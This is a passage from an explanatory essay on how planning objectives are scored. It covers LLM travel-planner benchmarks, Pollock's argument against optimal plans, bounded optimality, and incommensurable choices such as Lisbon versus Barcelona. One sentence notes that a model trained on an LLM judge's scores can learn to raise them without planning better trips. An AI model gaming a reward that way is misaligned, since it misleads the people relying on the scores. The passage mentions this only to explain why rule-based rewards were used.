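Setting $A$ to 0.7169 gives $r \approx 0.84$. From this they estimate that TripScore finds the right answer 69.5% of the time, or about 83% as often as an expert does. That estimate looks too high, because the calculation treats 60.75% as agreement with a single expert, whereas Qu and colleagues compared the score with the majority vote of three. In the same model the majority is right more than 90% of the time, and using its reliability instead lowers the estimate for TripScore to roughly 63%.

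To check the model, they predict how often all three experts should agree. The prediction, 59.4%, is close to the observed 59.00%, but this doesn't favour noise over taste as the cause of disagreement, because differing tastes would produce nearly the same number. Suppose every expert had always chosen one of the two plans. The three would then either all agree or split two to one, and in a split only one of the three pairs agrees. With 71.69% agreement between pairs, all three would have to agree 57.5% of the time, whatever caused the disagreement.

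Asking the same experts to judge the same itineraries again some weeks later, in reverse order, could show whether their disagreement is noise or taste. If it is noise, an expert should contradict her own earlier answers about as often as she contradicts a colleague. If it is taste, she should repeat her earlier answers and still disagree with her colleague. Their disagreement should also shrink when both judge for the same travellers, described in detail, such as a retired couple who dislike long walks and can spend £150 a day.

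Some experts might have no settled preference even with a full description and plenty of time. The researchers could then make one plan slightly better, such as by cutting its price by £20. If the two plans were equally good before, the experts should now prefer the cheaper one. If they notice and welcome the saving but still don't prefer that plan, the two were probably incommensurable. The choices in the original study can't show whether plans were equally good or incommensurable, because the experts couldn't give either answer. An expert with no preference had to pick a plan or reject both.

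Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Adding judges would average out errors, and separate weights for different kinds of traveller would account for differences in taste. But if neither plan is better, any score that ranks one above the other is arbitrary, and collecting more labels won't fix that.

### Training on the score

Qu and colleagues also used the score to train planners. For each request, the model wrote eight plans and the evaluator scored them. Training then made plans like those that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward included only the rule-based grades, because a model can learn to raise an LLM judge's scores without planning better trips (an instance of Goodhart's law).

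Training mainly improved validity. Before training, Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, produced valid plans for about 35% of the 219 free-text test requests. Training it to imitate valid plans written by GPT-4o raised this to 65%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 71%. The average score of the valid plans hardly changed, rising from 3.49 to 3.52. This comparison is imperfect because the untrained model may have succeeded mainly on easier requests. Still, the scores provide little evidence that training improved the plans beyond making more of them valid.

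The 2025 version of the paper includes no test of whether travellers preferred the results. In the revised version, experts compared valid plans from Qwen3-14B with plans from GPT-5.4, a much newer OpenAI model. For free-text requests, they chose GPT-5.4's plan 78.5% of the time before Qwen3-14B was trained and 51.3% afterwards. These figures count only the pairs on which all three experts agreed, so they exclude the cases where quality was most disputed. They also need some caution because the revised version repeats many of the original results to the last digit, including the experts' rates of agreement, but credits GPT-5.4 with plans that the original attributes to GPT-4o.

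Qu and colleagues report a live test on about 539,000 itineraries, in which users accepted 16.1% of the trained model's plans, compared with 7.35% from the commercial LLM it replaced. These users had a trip in mind, but they accepted the plans before travelling, so the test doesn't measure whether they enjoyed the trip. The acceptance rate would also rise if the service produced fewer broken plans, even if its best plans were no better than before.

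### Asking the traveller

A planner that doesn't know what a traveller wants can ask. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TravelBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents do this. It uses 1,100 real requests from Amap, Alibaba's map service. The agent can answer 500 of them directly and needs to ask questions about another 500. The remaining 100 can't be solved with the available tools and information, and the agent has to recognise this.

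For requests that require the agent to ask questions, a second LLM plays the user, following a profile of preferences that the agent can't see. An LLM judge scores the conversation from 1 to 5 on several criteria, including whether the agent asked useful questions without burdening the user. The benchmark converts these scores to a scale of 0 to 100 and deducts points for tool-use errors.

| Model | Needs questions | Direct answer | Unsolvable | Overall |
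|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 62.6 | 82.6 | 83.7 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 51.3 | 72.5 |
| Kimi-K2-0925 | 50.0 | 61.6 | 94.0 | 68.5 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 is best at the first two tasks but fails to recognise about half of the unsolvable requests. Qwen-Plus comes first overall because the total gives each column equal weight. That weighting is a choice, and a traveller who seldom makes unsolvable requests would do better with DeepSeek-V3.2. The judge is about as reliable as a person. On the 1-to-5 scale, its marks differ from a human's by 0.52 on average, while two humans' marks differ by 0.48.

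TravelBench uses LLMs to determine which requests require asking the user questions. Cheng and colleagues ran two models three times each on every request, and classed a request as needing questions if every one of the six runs included at least one. A request could therefore be classed as directly answerable even if both models wrongly guessed what the user wanted.

The hidden profile also assumes that the traveller's preferences exist before the conversation starts. In *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents and found that preferences often emerge and change during planning, as people see what is on offer. The travel agents probed for preferences, pointed out ambiguities and helped clients settle conflicts between their wishes. The AI tools the travellers tried often rushed to produce an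 itinerary. The sample is small, and the travellers used the tools in the summer of 2024, so the criticism of AI may be out of date, though the finding about people is less likely to be. If a traveller learns how much she values an extra day only by comparing actual trips, the planner cannot find out that preference at the start.

Newer benchmarks allow for some of this change. The 153 conversations in *Trip+* (2026) include cases where the traveller's situation changes or events force a new plan. Agents often lose track of what the traveller wanted earlier, and even their feasible plans fit the traveller's profile poorly. Conversations in *TRIP-Bench* run up to 15 user turns, and the hard ones include ambiguous requests and repeated revisions. Even advanced models succeed on at most 50% of the easy tasks and fewer than 10% of the hardest.

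*Behavior2Trip* (2026) tests agents that infer a user's preferences from a record of their behaviour instead of asking. This saves the user some effort, but some of the recorded choices may be arbitrary.

### Travellers who want different things

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 650 group trips, with an average of 4.2 travellers whose preferences count. LLMs play the travellers in a group chat. Each traveller has a private list of preferences, labelled must, prefer, avoid or reject. In 77.4% of the tasks, at least two preferences conflict. The agent can ask someone to compromise, or accept a points penalty to split the group for part of the trip.

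Each traveller $i$ gets a utility $u_i$ from the final plan. Meeting a "must" adds 2 points and meeting a "prefer" adds 1, while violating an "avoid" takes away 1 and violating a "reject" takes away 2. For a group of $N$ that stays together, the benchmark reports two figures:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i, \qquad \text{fairness} = 100 \cdot \frac{\min_i u_i}{\max_i u_i}$$

Suppose one plan gives two friends 12 and 4 points, and another gives them 7 each. The first plan has higher utility (an average of 8 against 7) but lower fairness (33 against 100). Cheng and colleagues report the two measures separately and don't decide how much utility a gain in fairness is worth. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, a dull plan worth 1 point to each friend also has a fairness of 100. Averaging the points also assumes that a "must" matters equally to everyone, and the benchmark's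 designers had to choose that common scale themselves.

Cheng and colleagues tested nine models, including some from 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest group utility (10.47) and the highest fairness score (54.2). It discovered 64% of the travellers' preferences, while no other model found more than 31%. However, only 8% of its plans passed all nine checks on transport, lodging, timing and cost. The best model on that measure, Qwen3.5-Plus, reached 12%. An LLM judge that looked mainly at the process gave GPT-5.1 85.2 out of 100, although only 1% of that model's plans were valid. Agents had to submit a single final plan and could not revise it after the travellers commented, so the validity figures may understate what they could do in ordinary use.

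None of these scores identifies the ideal trip. Some benchmark builders ask people to write reference itineraries but accept that a plan can differ from the reference and still be valid. *TREK* supplies a plan, verified by people, that provably reaches the maximum score. That plan is an optimum under TREK's scoring rules, though the traveller might still prefer another. GroupTravelBench has too many possible group itineraries to search for even this limited kind of optimum, so Cheng and colleagues can't express utility as a percentage of the best achievable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest among the models, at 10.47, but nobody knows how much higher a plan could have scored.

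## A robot with errands to run: when no plan is the best

A travel benchmark fixes the request before it scores a plan, so all the plans it compares are for the same trip. An office robot can nearly always add another errand to the one in hand, so the plans it compares may cover different errands. John Pollock (2006), in *Against Optimality*, argues that this undermines the usual theory of planning, which aims to find the best plan. Pollock, a philosopher who also built reasoning programs, had in mind machines such as a rover exploring an unknown planet. He assumes that the machine has a number for the value of every outcome, so his problem remains even when someone has managed to define how outcomes are scored.

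### Why whole plans have to be compared

In classical decision theory, an agent chooses actions one at a time, always taking the one with the highest expected value. Pollock objects with the example of a one-ton truck that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Both loads fit at once, but carrying them together may damage the springs. He gives no figures, so suppose delivering each metal is worth 10, a trip costs 1, and overloading causes damage of 4 on average.

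| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Gold only | 9 |
| Silver only | 9 |
| Both in one trip | 15 |
| Gold on one trip, silver on another | 18 |

The overloaded trip is the best single action. Making two trips is better, but an agent that compares only single actions never considers that plan. Taking the gold alone makes sense only as part of a plan that also fetches the silver.

Actions can also interfere with each other. A delivery robot with a low battery may do best to recharge before delivering a parcel. But if it picks a cheap charging station across town, where other jobs will keep it busy all afternoon, it may do better to deliver the parcel first.

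Pollock concludes that agents must choose between plans. He expects AI researchers to answer "Of course. So what?", because they already compare plans. He objects to their next step, which is to keep the rest of the classical theory and tell the agent to adopt a plan only if no competing plan has a higher expected value.

### How another errand reverses the ranking

Pollock's office robot has to copy a document and deliver it to one of two offices. It could visit both, but the second copy would be wasted. Pollock says two plans compete if carrying out both is worth less than carrying out at least one of them alone. Suppose a delivered copy is worth 12, and the trip subtracts 2 for office 1 and 4 for office 2. Visiting office 1 is then worth 10, visiting office 2 is worth 8, and visiting both is worth only 6, so the two single-office plans compete and the plan to visit office 1 is better.

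Now let the robot add recharging its battery, worth 5, and collecting the mail, worth 4.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Office 1 | 10 |
| Office 2, recharge | 13 |
| Office 1, recharge | 15 |
| Office 2, recharge, mail | 17 |
| Office 1, recharge, mail | 19 |

Each plan competes with the one above it and is better than it. As long as there is another worthwhile errand to add, every plan has a better competitor, so the rule forbids the robot to adopt any of them. Pollock considers this result absurd and rejects the rule.

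Pollock argues that banning padded plans, on the grounds that recharging has nothing to do with the document, would not save the rule. The plan with two truck trips also joins two unrelated deliveries, so the ban would exclude it too and bring back the problem of the overloaded truck.

A better repair is to settle the list of goals first and compare only plans that deal with the whole list. If the list contains the document and the battery, office 1 with recharging is best, at 15. But the best plan can change with the list. Suppose the charger stands beside office 2, so that recharging is worth 9 to a robot that delivers there and 5 to one that delivers to office 1. Office 1 is best when only the document is on the list, but adding the battery makes office 2 best, by 17 to 15. A rover's goals also change as it works. For example, when it detects a sandstorm, it acquires the goal of finding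 shelter.

### A plan for the robot's whole life

The argument works only for plans that can be extended, and a *universal plan* cannot be. It specifies what the agent should do in every situation for the rest of its existence, so no errand can be added to it. Since an agent can follow only one universal plan, the one with the highest expected value would be the optimum.

Pollock objects to their size. An agent that considers only 300 yes-or-no features can distinguish $2^{300}$ situations, or about $10^{90}$. He cites an estimate of $10^{78}$ elementary particles in the universe. He finds it preposterous to suppose that a real agent could plan for everything it might meet, even with general rules that might each cover many situations.

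Pollock's case is weaker here, as one of his own examples shows. A table holds 300 blocks, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Removing a block earns $100, and each push costs $2. Each block has a 50% chance of being greasy, in which case the arm succeeds only one time in ten. The agent has 300 chances to push a button, and between pushes it can pay $1 to look at the table. By his count, the agent could reach at least about $10^{744}$ states of knowledge, and he found no existing planning program that could solve the problem. People immediately see that the agent should push every button once and never look. The first push of a button gains $53 on average, while a second gains only $8 because a block that is still there after the first push must be greasy.

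Pollock takes this to show that a planner needs to consider only the states its chosen plan might lead to. But it also shows that a problem with an enormous number of situations can have a best plan that fits in one sentence. The network trained in the Gigaflow driving simulator returns an action for any traffic situation its inputs can describe, which makes it something like a universal plan for simulated driving, though nobody has shown that it is optimal. Even when there are too many situations to write a separate instruction for each, a compact policy may still cover them all and work well.

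### Locally global planning

Pollock's alternative starts from *local plans*, small plans for particular goals. The agent merges the local plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a *master plan*. Thirty local plans of ten steps each make a master plan of 300 instructions, which a machine can easily store. The agent then judges a new local plan $P$ by how much it would add to the expected value of the master plan $M$:

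$$MEV(P, M) = EV(M + P) - EV(M)$$

This takes the context into account. Recharging adds little, for instance, if the robot already plans to replace the battery.

Simply adding plans isn't enough, because a better plan often has to replace an old one. Pollock's final principle therefore covers any change $C$, which may delete several local plans and add several others. It is rational to make the change if and only if

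$$EV(M \Delta C) > EV(M)$$

where $M \Delta C$ is the master plan after the change. He calls this *locally global planning*.

Suppose the office robot starts with no plans and first considers delivering to office 2. Adopting that plan raises the master plan's value from 0 to 8, and adding a recharge, at the original value of 5, raises it to 13. The robot then considers delivering to office 1. Making both deliveries would lower the total to 11, but replacing office 2 with office 1 raises it to 15, so the robot makes the swap. It never has to determine whether a better plan exists.

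This kind of planning has no natural end, so the agent keeps looking for improvements and, when it has to act, uses the best master plan it has found. Pollock distinguishes this from Herbert Simon's satisficing. As Pollock describes it, a satisficing robot with a threshold of 9 would reject office 2, worth 8, even if it had thought of nothing else. It would accept office 1, worth 10, and keep it even if it later found something better. Under Pollock's principle, the robot provisionally accepts any plan that is better than doing nothing and replaces it when it finds a better one.

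The agent can use the principle to judge whether a change is an improvement, but not to decide which changes to consider. If the truck's master plan is the overloaded trip, worth 15, replacing that trip with a gold-only trip lowers the value to 9. An agent that tried one replacement at a time would never reach the 18 points for two trips, because that requires deleting one plan and adding two others in a single change. Pollock sketches a search that works backwards from goals. He assumes that the values of separate plans usually add up, and that the agent can find and repair the exceptions. He calls these ideas highly speculative, and he had not built a planner that used them.

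The principle also doesn't specify how long to search before acting. If the robot identifies office 1 as an option only after it has walked to office 2, the discovery comes too late to help.

### Setting a horizon

One direct reply to Pollock is that a real robot has a limited working life. If there are finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*, then there are finitely many policies, and at least one has the highest expected total. The standard algorithm, as Boutilier and colleagues describe it, works backwards, finding the best action in each state with one step left, then using those results to find the best action with two steps left, and so on. The robot can no longer add errands without limit, because each one uses steps that another might need.

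In principle, one could also call a local plan best if it belongs to the best plan for the robot's whole life. Pollock therefore goes too far when he claims that optimality is not even well defined outside "toy problems", meaning small problems with few relevant actions and conditions. He accepts that optimising makes sense when an agent can construct a universal plan with a short enough horizon, and thinks this might work for a mail-delivery robot.

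However, the designer has to choose the horizon, and the choice can change what the robot should do first. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a robot gains 3 points in every state where no coffee request is outstanding and 1 point in every state where no mail is waiting. It can fetch either item in one step. Delivering the mail always works, but delivering the coffee works only 30% of the time. With two steps left, fetching the mail first has an expected value of 1, compared with 0.9 for the coffee. With three steps left, fetching the coffee first is better, with an expected value of 2.43 compared with 2 for the mail, because the robot can try to deliver it twice and an early success earns points for longer.

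For a robot with no fixed finishing time, the total reward may grow without limit, so totals may not separate good policies from bad ones. The usual remedy is *discounting*, which multiplies a reward received $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. This keeps the total finite and restores an optimal policy, but somebody has to choose $\gamma$, and the choice can change which errand the robot should prefer. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an errand worth 10 points in ten steps counts for about 3.5, less than one worth 5 points now. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it counts for about 9, which is more. Boutilier and colleagues say that for many realistic AI tasks it is hard to justify discounting at all. One can instead maximise the average reward per step, which is a different standard of success.

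Even when an optimum exists, the robot may be unable to find it. If the robot always knows the full state, computing time grows only moderately with the number of states, but each additional yes-or-no feature doubles that number. The problem is much harder if the robot sees only part of the state, as when it can't tell from the corridor whether mail has arrived. Computing time can then grow exponentially even if the horizon is fixed. If the horizon is endless and future rewards are discounted, no algorithm can solve every case (the problem is undecidable). These are worst cases, and Boutilier and colleagues point out that many practical problems have structure that makes them easier.

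### The best program for a given machine

Another reply keeps the optimum but applies it to the robot's program. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian objected to the ideal of an agent that always takes the best action, because working out that action takes time. A chess program that finds the right move, but takes $10^{50}$ times too long, is useless in a tournament. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define an agent as *bounded-optimal* if its program is

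$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $M$ is the machine (not Pollock's master plan), $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments it may face, with a probability for each. $V$ is the expected value of what happens when the machine runs program $l$, including the effects of any delay. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold at most $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Because that number is finite, at least one of the programs has the best expected result at tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

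They do find the best program in simpler cases. Suppose a machine has three procedures for making a decision, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The machine must answer when a deadline arrives, which is equally likely at any moment in the next ten seconds, and an unfinished procedure gives no answer. The 7-second procedure finishes in time in only 30% of cases, so running it alone has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 5-second procedure alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. No sequence of the three does better, so the best program doesn't need the 7-second procedure, even though it gives the best answers.

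The same method improved a simulated mail sorter, which has to read each postcode before the next letter arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

Bounded optimality addresses how long to think before acting, which Pollock's principle leaves open. It doesn't necessarily conflict with his approach, because the best program for some machine might keep improving a master plan without ever looking for an optimal one. The designer still has to find that program, and Russell and Subramanian expect the strict standard to be hard to meet for larger sets of programs. They propose a looser standard, under which a program is good enough if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well as any rival does on the original machine.

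The definition also requires the designer to specify how likely each environment is, which is difficult for a rover on an unknown planet. The value function must assign a number to every possible history of the agent and its surroundings. Russell and Subramanian treat that function as external to the agent and part of the problem the designer has to solve. If nobody can say how many late deliveries are as bad as one flat battery, a faster machine or a better program won't provide that number.

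## Lisbon or Barcelona: options that cannot be ranked

Pollock's robot has a number for the value of every outcome. People often can't supply such numbers, even for choices they understand well. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang (2025) gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Someone may prefer neither city and still not think them equally good, which makes the two incommensurable. Wang calls such a choice a *hard choice* and argues that current AI agents can neither recognise hard choices nor settle them as people do.

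### The small-improvement test

Using a price cut to check whether the travel experts' two plans were equally good is an example of the *small-improvement test*. Suppose the Lisbon trip costs £140 less than the Barcelona trip.

1. Ask her to compare the two trips. She prefers neither.
2. Take £20 off the price of Lisbon. She prefers this cheaper Lisbon trip to the original one.
3. Ask her to compare the cheaper Lisbon trip with Barcelona. She still prefers neither.

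If the two cities had been equally good, then by transitivity she would prefer the cheaper Lisbon trip to Barcelona. She doesn't prefer it, so the cities were not equally good. A discount of £300 might still persuade her, because options can be incommensurable at some prices and easy to rank at others.

The test compares options, not objectives. Money and architecture are very different things, but if Lisbon were only £1 cheaper, she might choose Barcelona without hesitating. Wang makes the same point with fruit. One shopper may be indifferent between a bag of 3 apples and 4 oranges and a bag of 1 apple and 7 oranges, while another can't rank them. The fruit is the same, so the difference lies in the shoppers' preferences.

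### Parity, vagueness or ignorance

Philosophers disagree about why the discount fails to settle the matter. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls this fourth relation being *on a par*. Her case combines the small-improvement test with a *chaining argument*, which is meant to show that the options are still comparable. Applied to the cities, the chaining argument starts with a Barcelona trip so bad that Lisbon is clearly better, perhaps because every Gaudí building is closed. We then improve that trip in tiny steps, opening one room at a time, until it becomes the real one. Chang holds that a tiny change in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. Lisbon and the real Barcelona must therefore be comparable, and since none of the three usual relations holds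 between them, they must be on a par.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the chaining argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but removing enough grains does. If "comparable" is vague in the way "heap" is, many tiny steps could add up to a change that no single step seems to make. If the word is precise, Elson argues, the chaining argument either assumes its conclusion or gives people who doubt it no reason to accept it.

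John Broome thinks that incommensurability is a kind of vagueness. Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, Lisbon may be neither clearly better than Barcelona nor clearly not better over a range of prices. Chang accepts that the small-improvement test alone is consistent with this view. She replies that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation and have nothing left to discuss, but someone who stipulates that Lisbon is better still has to ask how the cities really compare.

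According to *epistemicism*, which Paul Forrester defends, either one city is better or they are exactly equal, and the traveller doesn't know which. If she has little idea which city is better or by how much, she still won't know after a £20 discount. Wang calls this a minority position and rejects it, because he thinks some choices stay hard even with full information. He cites Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Wang thinks the student would have been torn even if he had known exactly what each choice would achieve. An epistemicist can answer that the student still wouldn't have known how much each result was worth.

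The small-improvement test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the traveller could remain undecided after the discount under any of them. But the explanations have different implications for someone writing an objective. Suppose the traveller can say only that Barcelona's architecture is worth between £100 and £200 to her.

| Explanation | What the range means | What the designer should do |
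|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One figure is right, but she doesn't know it | Estimate the figure and use it as a weight |
| Vagueness | No single figure is right | Pick a figure in the range and call it a stipulation |
| Parity | No figure captures how the cities compare | Allow a verdict of "on a par" and decide who acts on it |

If the problem is ignorance and every figure in the range is equally likely, the best estimate is £150. Barcelona is then ahead by £10, and a £20 discount puts Lisbon ahead by £10. An ordinary weighted sum handles this well, and asking the traveller more questions may improve the estimate. If the problem is vagueness, more questions won't uncover a correct figure. Parity makes the designer's job hardest. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* argues that even giving each option a range of values instead of a single value can't represent parity.

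### What a score leaves out

Wang's case against current AI agents starts with how they combine objectives. A weighted sum gives each city a number, so it assumes completeness. With the architecture valued at £150, the sum ranks Barcelona first by £10, but the result doesn't show that valuing it at £100 or £200 would have been just as defensible.

A program can avoid weights by listing every Pareto-efficient option, as the next section describes. Both cities would be on the list, but so would options that are easy to rank, such as a trip that costs £1 less but is six days shorter. The list would also include both bags of fruit, whether the shopper was indifferent between them or unable to rank them. Wang accepts that researchers use such lists mainly to discard inferior options, but he objects that no later step in the usual methods separates hard choices from easy ones or from ties.

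He calls this the *Identification Problem* and derives three difficulties from it for *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values:

- *Blockage*. Experts might all agree that fairness and efficiency both matter and that no exact ratio between them is correct. A program that needs an exact ratio can't represent what they agree on.
- *Untrustworthiness*. People would be wary of a student who found Sartre's dilemma easy, and they may be equally wary of a machine that finds no choice hard.
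- *Unreliability*. Someone who books Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it after long thought. A program that learns from her booking can't tell which.

The second difficulty seems the weakest, since Wang points out that people have long relied on ordinary software for which no choice is hard. Blockage is a limitation, but it need not lead to bad choices. If every weight between £100 and £200 is defensible, a program that uses £150 always makes a defensible choice, though it hides the fact that somebody chose the weight.

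Unreliability matters most for systems that learn rewards from people's choices, including a travel score fitted to the choices of experts who had no way to say that two itineraries were incommensurable. Wang doubts that adding this answer would help, because few people can distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. But people can take the small-improvement test without knowing the word "incommensurable". *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) presents ways to measure how incomplete someone's preferences are while giving her an incentive to answer truthfully. Choices alone can therefore distinguish some ties from incommensurable options, but ruling out that the person is unsure is much harder.

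### Several scores instead of one

Wang suggests that an agent could recognise hard choices by scoring options with several weighted sums whose weights differ slightly. The agent would prefer one option to another only if that option scored higher on every sum. If the sums ranked the options differently, the agent would report a hard choice. Wang takes the idea from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare the permissible rankings to members of a jury.

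For the traveller, two scores are enough to show how this works. One values Barcelona's architecture at £100 and the other at £200.

| Lisbon is cheaper by | Score using £100 | Score using £200 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £140 | Lisbon ahead by £40 | Barcelona ahead by £60 | Hard choice |
| £160 | Lisbon ahead by £60 | Barcelona ahead by £40 | Hard choice |
| £210 | Lisbon ahead by £110 | Lisbon ahead by £10 | Lisbon |

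The £20 discount doesn't change the result, so the agent behaves like the traveller in the small-improvement test. Engineers already use sets of weights in *robust optimisation* to find a choice that works well even if the weights are wrong. Unlike Wang's method, robust optimisation assumes that a correct set of weights exists.

Wang hasn't built or tested such an agent. Someone would have to decide which weights are permissible, and the limits would be suspiciously sharp, because the choice is hard at a saving of £199 and easy at £201. The agent would also almost never find two different trips equally good, because trips that come out equal when the architecture is worth £100 can't also be equal when it is worth £200, unless they offer the same amount of architecture. Still, the proposal shows that the Identification Problem comes from using a single score or an unranked list, since a program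 built entirely from weighted sums can flag a hard choice if it uses more than one sum.

### Do language models recognise hard choices?

Wang says all current AI agents face the Identification Problem, but he concedes that his argument about weighted sums may not apply directly to LLMs. An LLM asked about the two cities generates text without calculating a score for each one. Advanced models readily describe such a choice as hard and explain why.

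Another of his reasons for doubt is that an LLM only plays the part of a decision-maker, since it has no wish to save money or see Gaudí's buildings. He also argues that no study has shown an LLM distinguishing incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones. Economists who study LLMs usually assume that the model either prefers one option or is indifferent. Studies of moral dilemmas look for conflicts between principles, which also arise in easy choices. If a model gives each city a 50% chance, that might reflect a tie or a lack of information.

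This case is much weaker. Whether an LLM truly chooses matters little to a traveller whose agent has just bought the ticket. The lack of studies doesn't show that models can't do it, and researchers could run the small-improvement test on a model, varying the discount and the order of the cities. A model that treats the cities as equal should switch to Lisbon at the smallest discount. One that consistently declines to rank them over a range of discounts would be behaving like the traveller, though both might only be uncertain which city is better.

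Wang also points out that developers use a single reward to settle the trade-offs between objectives during training. However, that reward ranks the model's answers, not the cities, so it can give the highest score to an answer that says neither city is better.

### The money pump

The main objection to incomplete preferences is that they can cost an agent money. Suppose the traveller holds a ticket for the discounted Lisbon trip. A dealer offers to swap it for Barcelona, and she may accept, because she doesn't prefer Lisbon. He then offers to swap Barcelona for Lisbon at the original price, and she may accept again, because she doesn't prefer Barcelona. She now has the trip she started with but has paid £20 more for it. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*.

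In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley credits this money pump to Chang and argues that an agent can avoid it by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. The traveller turned down the discounted Lisbon trip when she took Barcelona, so she refuses full-price Lisbon, which is worse, and keeps Barcelona. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred full-price Lisbon to Barcelona. Thornley shows that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices.

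Sami Petersen proves a related result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. His agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks one that was not worse than any other at any earlier stage. It never follows a plan that it could have foreseen would leave it worse off, even if chance affects the outcome.

Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, published a more elaborate case for completeness before either of these replies. He agrees that the simple pump is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the traveller may stop at Barcelona. A careful traveller would refuse the first swap anyway, because it might lead to something worse than she has and can't lead to anything she prefers. But Gustafsson shows how a dealer can exploit this caution. In a version with cities, the traveller holds a ticket to Lisbon and knows that the dealer will make four offers in turn, stopping when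 she accepts one:

1. Keep Lisbon and pay £10.
2. Keep Lisbon and pay £20.
3. Swap Lisbon for Barcelona.
4. Swap Lisbon for Barcelona and pay £10.

If she refuses all four, she keeps Lisbon for free. She works backwards from the last offer. None of these small payments is enough to make her prefer one city to the other, so she might accept or refuse offer 4. At offer 3, refusing could mean paying £10 extra for Barcelona later and can't get her anything she prefers to Barcelona, so she would accept. At offer 2, she would be choosing between Lisbon for £20 and Barcelona, and might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore cost her £20 instead of £10, with no prospect of anything she prefers, so she accepts and pays the dealer £10 for a trip she already had.

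Thornley's policy also blocks this pump. After refusing Barcelona at offer 3, the traveller can't accept it at a higher price at offer 4, and after refusing to pay £10, she can't agree to pay £20. So she can refuse every offer without risk.

Gustafsson objects that policies of this kind give weight to sunk costs. By offer 4 the cheaper Barcelona trip is gone, and he argues that only the remaining options should matter. He considers an agent that keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it, and he sees nothing irrational in departing when it has no preference either way. Even if this shows that rationality doesn't require the policy, it doesn't show that following the policy is irrational, and a designer can program an agent to follow it. The agent must remember what it has turned down, so a booking assistant that forgets each conversation would still be vulnerable.

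A commenter on Petersen's post also worries that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that the same agent might pick differently if it faced the same options again, so its choice doesn't reveal a preference. The worry hardly matters for a holiday planner, which ought to book a hotel in Barcelona once it has bought a flight there. It matters more for Thornley's project, which uses incomplete preferences to design AI systems that let people shut them down.

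### When a coin toss is good enough

An agent that recognises a hard choice can pick at random, ask a person, or try to resolve the choice. For Wang, resolving it means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, as Sartre's student could do by deciding what kind of person to be. Wang's *Resolution Problem* is that no known AI agent can revise its own objectives in this way. Some programs adjust their rewards, but only under higher-level rules that people wrote. Wang is unsure whether anyone should try to remove this limitation, because an agent that can rewrite its objectives may come to pursue ones its users reject.

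Wang thinks tossing a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday is entirely appropriate, although by his account Chang would see something wrong even in that. In other cases a coin toss would be an evasion. One of Wang's examples is a 2020 study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues of how to allocate livers from dead donors in the United States. Sending livers further helps the sickest patients in every region, but the longer journey costs more and puts the organ at greater risk.

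Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donor livers. One policy ranks patients nationwide by medical urgency, minus a penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. The hard choice is how large to make the penalty. Once somebody has set it, a program can rank the patients for each liver. The researchers compared the policies on total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how ill the recipients were. They identified the Pareto-efficient policies and left the choice among them to policymakers.

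If those policymakers chose a policy by coin toss, they could not give the patients who lose by it a reason for the choice. A lottery between two patients whom the policy ranks equally is easier to defend, since it gives both the same chance. Setting the penalty also involves people with different interests and unequal power. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends Chang's idea of parity to such groups and treats resolving their hard choices as a political matter.

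Chang would have a machine stop at a hard choice and wait for a person. That works for choosing a liver policy, which people can debate for months, but a car in traffic can't wait. Engineers have to decide in advance how the car will handle hard choices, including which ones it may settle at random. Once the car has chosen at random, it has to stick to that choice. If it chose again at random every tenth of a second which side of an obstacle to pass, it might hit the obstacle.

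## Choosing a journey with several objectives kept apart

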